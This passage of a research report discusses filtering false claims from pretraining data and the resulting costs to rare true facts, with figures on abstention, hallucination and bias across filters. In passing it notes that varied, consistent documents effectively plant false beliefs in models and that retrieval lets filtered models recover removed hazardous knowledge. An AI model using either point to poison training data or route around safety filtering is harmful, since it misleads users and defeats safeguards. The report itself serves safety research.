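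The second study, Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), removed documents that a classifier scored as likely to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It replaced them from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered corpora had the same number of documents. Accuracy on questions about the dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, while results on mathematics were noisy across classifier cut-offs.

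When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. A truth filter would probably also make most of its mistakes on material close to its target. A filter aimed at medical myths, for example, might remove accurate pages about rare diseases before it affected pages about sport.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also found that accuracy on labelled examples didn't predict how well a filter would work. The best classifier on model-written test documents was a large model given written instructions, with an F1 score of 0.96. But adding it as a second check made the filter useless, and the trained model's knowledge of the dangerous subjects rose slightly. The researchers suspect that real web documents differed too much from the test documents. A developer testing a truth filter would therefore need to train models on the filtered data as well as check the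 filter's verdicts.

Removing smaller pieces of text can reduce the damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. They compared deleting whole documents with filtering individual tokens, either by hiding them from the model or by excluding them from the loss. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less harm to knowledge of biology. A truth filter could delete a parish website's legend about a well and keep the date of the bridge in the next paragraph.

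Their results also suggest that mistaken deletions matter more for larger models. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered text and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. The gap was narrower for smaller models.

### Whether the model abstains or invents an answer

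The harm from deleting a true claim depends on how the model then answers questions about it. Admitting ignorance is less harmful than inventing a date. *Position* (2026), a paper about removing the influence of particular documents from models, says fabrication is an expected result of removing information, because the model lacks the evidence it needs. It also notes that a model may still answer correctly if other documents contain the same information.

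The two studies of dangerous knowledge can't show which response is more common, because their tests were multiple-choice. Rathi and Radford trained their models to chat, then collected free responses to medical questions. Models trained with token filtering were about ten times less correct than models trained on all the text, and about four times less coherent and relevant. That suggests some answers sounded reasonable but were wrong, although the scores don't count abstentions separately.

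The difference between abstaining and inventing can change the threshold for deletion. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an abstention costs 1 and a wrong answer costs k. One claim in the corpus is the model's only evidence on a question, and the model will learn it if it stays. Without the claim, the model invents a wrong answer with probability g and abstains otherwise. The average cost is then

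(1 − g) + gk.

This is C_t, the cost of losing the claim if it is true. If the claim is false, keeping it costs k, while deleting it still leaves the cost above, so C_f is the difference between them. C_t and C_f therefore add up to k, and the threshold is

[(1 − g) + gk]/k.

Suppose a wrong answer is five times as bad as an abstention. If the model always abstains once a claim is deleted, deletion helps only when the claim is more than 20% likely to be false. This threshold rises to 60% if the model invents an answer half the time. If it always invents one, the threshold is 100% and deletion can't help, because the model's answer would then certainly be false. The formula doesn't apply to a myth that other pages correct, since deleting the myth could lead to a correct answer.

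*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that counts correct answers, invented answers and abstentions separately, shows that models can differ widely in how often they abstain rather than invent an answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the reference for 38.8% of the questions. Llama invented answers to 30.0% and abstained on about 31%, while Gemma invented answers to 58.7% and abstained on less than 3%.

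If these models treated deleted facts the same way, and a wrong answer again counted as five times as bad as an abstention, the threshold would be 59% for Llama and 97% for Gemma. A filter that was reasonable for one model would be far too strict for the other, even though both contain about the same amount of knowledge.

Some newer models abstained more often. GPT-oss-20B abstained on 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on about half. Mistaken deletions would probably cause these models to invent fewer answers than models that abstain less, though *KGHaluBench* cautions that abstaining so often makes a model less useful. All three models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models of autumn 2026.

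Partial deletion could be worse than complete deletion. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models abstained more when asked about invented items than about obscure real ones. If a filter deletes both pages about the village bridge but keeps a bus timetable that names the village, the model may recognise the name and guess the bridge's date.

Post-training can make this worse. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a question and training strengthens the ones that score best. Training sometimes strengthened an invented answer, and models were then much less likely to abstain when offered a choice between abstaining and that answer. The hardest questions contributed most to the problem. Deleting a fact makes questions about it harder, so a developer should avoid rewarding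 guesses on subjects where a filter has removed much of the data.

### Filtering by what the model already believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested its two filters, one based on outside documents and the other on the model's own beliefs. The tests covered biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, and used three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

The internal filter was a small classifier that used the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether each claim was true. The researchers trained it on claims about other subjects, which they had checked against Wikipedia. They applied the filters to Wikipedia text and to text the models had written. When the filters removed every claim in a document, the researchers replaced the document with a short statement that the model did not know or could not help.

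The table gives results for biographies written by one model, Mistral-7B. Claims count as supported if the person's Wikipedia page backs them up, and the number of claims excludes answers in which the model abstained.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Filter | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
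| Wikipedia | Internal signal | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model-written | Random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model-written | Outside documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model-written | Internal signal | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Filtering model-written text by the internal signal worked best. The researchers think unfamiliar facts encourage a model to make claims about things it doesn't know. The internal signal's advantage over outside documents was generally largest for subjects that rarely appear in a public web corpus.

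Much of the improvement came from shorter answers. Choosing claims at random raised the supported share from 29.6% to 53.4%, because shorter training documents taught the model to write less. Fine-tuning with the internal filter reduced unsupported claims per answer from about 44 to between 2 and 3, but it also reduced supported claims from about 19 to about 8, and the model declined to answer far more often.

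The internal filter makes sense for fine-tuning, where the model already has knowledge to use, but not for pretraining, which has to add knowledge the model lacks. For Llama 2, the classifier rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies. A pretraining filter built the same way would probably reject the bridge's date because the model had not been trained on it.

### Who loses text to filters

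A filter can remove a much larger share of some kinds of true claims than its average error rate suggests. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 true claims in the earlier example concern niche subjects. If the filter wrongly flags 400 of these and 580 of the other 8,800, its average error rate is still 10%, but it removes 40% of the true claims about niche subjects and less than 7% of the rest.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured unequal losses from filters that developers already use. They took five samples of English Common Crawl pages, each with about 103,000 documents, and identified the people mentioned who had Wikidata entries. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. Here, "post-colonial" covers people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

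| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Harmful-text filters removed more mentions of women, while quality filters removed more mentions of men. The removal of women's mentions is partly due to what the harmful-text filters look for. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, although it was not among the most common before filtering.

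The same percentage loss can also matter more for a group that is mentioned less often. An unfiltered sample contained about 85,000 mentions of Western men but only 5,300 of post-colonial women.

The study covers only people with Wikidata entries, so it leaves out nearly everyone whose only record is a local website. Stranisci and Hardmeier also didn't train models on the filtered text or test whether the removed statements were true. But a developer could use the same method on a filter for false claims, counting removals by region, language and subject before paying for a training run.

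### Whether models need to see falsehoods

Even when a deletion is correct, a model that has never seen the deleted myth might not recognise it when a user repeats it. Most of the evidence for this concern comes from studies of toxic language.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. In one corpus, a filter that removed about 9% of the data lowered the model's score for generating toxic text by 18.1 and its overall score for identifying toxicity by only 1.0.

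*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) makes a stronger case for keeping toxic text. Models trained on more of it recognised toxicity better. They also produced more toxic output at first, but methods applied after pretraining could reduce that output more easily. The paper adds that too much toxic text in the training data can make a model harder to correct.

Experiments on removing knowledge had the opposite result. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, and the models learned this better when medical text had been removed from their pretraining data, so they did not need medical knowledge to recognise what to refuse.

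O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the conflicting results. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can show it even after filtering, and may need examples of it to learn what to avoid. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents can keep the model from learning it.

Deleting pages that assert a health myth could prevent a model from learning it, but might also remove bad examples that would help the model learn to spot weak medical arguments. For the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a developer could delete most of the pages that assert it but keep detailed rebuttals, which also state the myth. In fine-tuning experiments, source labels and brief warnings have done little to stop models from treating false claims as true, so the rebuttals would need to explain the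 correct answer.

O'Brien and colleagues ran one experiment with false text. They had a model rewrite scientific papers on biological threats to include errors, then added the altered papers to the final stage of training. They expected the errors to suppress the true knowledge, but the false papers gave no clear benefit beyond filtering and often raised scores on tests of the subject. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

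A model may therefore learn the names and vocabulary of an obscure subject from an inaccurate page, which could help it interpret questions but also make its fabrications more convincing. None of these studies tested whether a model could rebut a false claim. To test this directly, researchers could train one model with pages that assert certain myths and another without those pages, then ask both whether the myths are true and why.

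### Ways to protect rare facts

A developer can act before, during or after pretraining to limit the damage from filtering. The table compares four methods, using the date of the village bridge as an example.

| Method | What the developer does | What happens to the date |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Deletes flagged claims only in subjects where enough of them are false | It stays in the corpus on its two pages |
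| Repetition and paraphrase | Generates many passages from a well-sourced page | The model has a better chance of learning it |
| Retrieval | Puts the page in a searchable collection | The model can look it up when someone asks |
| Abstention training | Trains the model to admit when it doesn't know | If the filter deletes it, the model is less likely to invent another |

**Separate thresholds.** In the example at the start, 14% of the flagged claims were false when the filter made few mistakes, compared with 4% on niche subjects. With a threshold of 10%, the developer should delete the first group and keep the niche claims. Suppose the corpus contains 10,000 claims of each kind. Deleting everything flagged would remove 320 false claims and 4,900 true ones. Keeping the flagged niche claims would leave 160 of those false claims in the corpus but save 3,920 of the true ones.

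A developer can estimate the share of flagged claims that are false by checking a sample in each subject. If 4% of 300 sampled claims were false, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, small enough to show that the true share was below 10%. Checking niche claims may require somebody who speaks the relevant language or can visit a parish archive, but 300 checks per subject are far fewer than checking every claim would require. Keeping doubtful text may also do less harm as computation grows, since large models trained for long enough can perform better with unfiltered text than with filtered text.

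**Repetition and paraphrase.** If a rare fact has good sources, the developer can expose the model to it more often. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to do this. In the paper's own method, Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or linking its facts to related ones, and then writes new training text using each approach.

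Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 obscure questions. Each method that generated new text produced about 4 billion words.

| Training on the relevant pages | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Repeating the pages | 15.9% |
| Paraphrasing them | 25.7% |
| Writing questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
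| Active Reading with a description of the type of test | 66.3% |

Variety seems to account for much of the difference. Nearly all the answers appeared in the text each method generated, but Active Reading's text was less repetitive. Giving a reliable page ten times the weight, as in simple source-quality weighting, may therefore teach a model fewer facts than training it on ten different passages based on that page.

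Recall fell substantially when the researchers trained on 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia documents, but raising the learning rate and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text restored it. They then generated 1 trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, about 167,000 tokens per article, and trained on them alongside ordinary text. The resulting model answered 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, up from 7.3%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%.

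Repeating rare facts also makes the choice of source more important. If the parish website gave the wrong year, Active Reading could copy the error into hundreds of varied documents. Slocum and colleagues found that varied, consistent documents are an effective way to plant a false belief, so a developer should check the page before expanding it. The generating model could also add its own mistakes.

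Introducing rare facts late in training can also weaken a model's existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unknown facts made models worse at answering questions about unrelated facts they already knew. The harm was substantially smaller when the training data still included some known facts of the same kind. Dates of unfamiliar bridges should therefore be safer to add alongside dates of famous ones.

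**Retrieval.** A developer can remove a page from training but keep it in a searchable collection, where the model can read it when a user asks about the bridge. *Deep Ignorance* shows that this can work even after a filter has removed nearly everything about a subject. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. This was a weakness in a filter meant to block dangerous knowledge, but it is useful when the removed pages contain rare facts.

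A model can also answer better with a page in its prompt than by memorising it. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% with the relevant page in its prompt, about the same as after Active Reading. A 70-billion-parameter model given the page scored 90.6%. The prompt always contained the right page, but a real search may miss it. Retrieval also makes answers slower and needs more storage and computation.

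Retrieval doesn't guarantee that the model will use a page correctly. *HalluHard* contains 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding, each with follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if its cited source did not exist or did not back it up. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims was about 30% with web search and about 60% without it. The models often cited a real source but added details that it didn't contain. *HalluHard*'s questions are deliberately hard, and GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on the shorter questions of SimpleQA.

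Moving a doubtful page from the training corpus to a searchable collection prevents it from influencing the model on other questions, but the model may still repeat the page's claims when it retrieves it, so the page still needs a reliability estimate. The collection can at least show the user where a claim came from, which a model answering from memory often can't do reliably.

Abstention training, which teaches a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, reduces the harm from mistakenly deleting a fact but doesn't restore the fact. The theorem on once-seen facts doesn't rule out this benefit, because it applies only to base models.

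It is difficult to teach a model to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that several earlier methods increased abstention but considerably reduced accuracy. It uses reinforcement learning that accounts for what the model knows, and reports more abstention on unknown questions without suppressing answers to solvable ones. In one unstable setting, though, a model quickly began to abstain on every question and then stopped learning.

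Successful abstention training would also change which claims a developer should delete. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as an abstention, reducing invented answers from half of all unknown questions to none would mean deleting a lone claim when its probability of being false exceeds 20%, rather than 60%. The filter could then be stricter, but only if the trained model did abstain on the facts it had lost. A developer could test this by deleting some verified rare facts before pretraining and asking about them after post-training.
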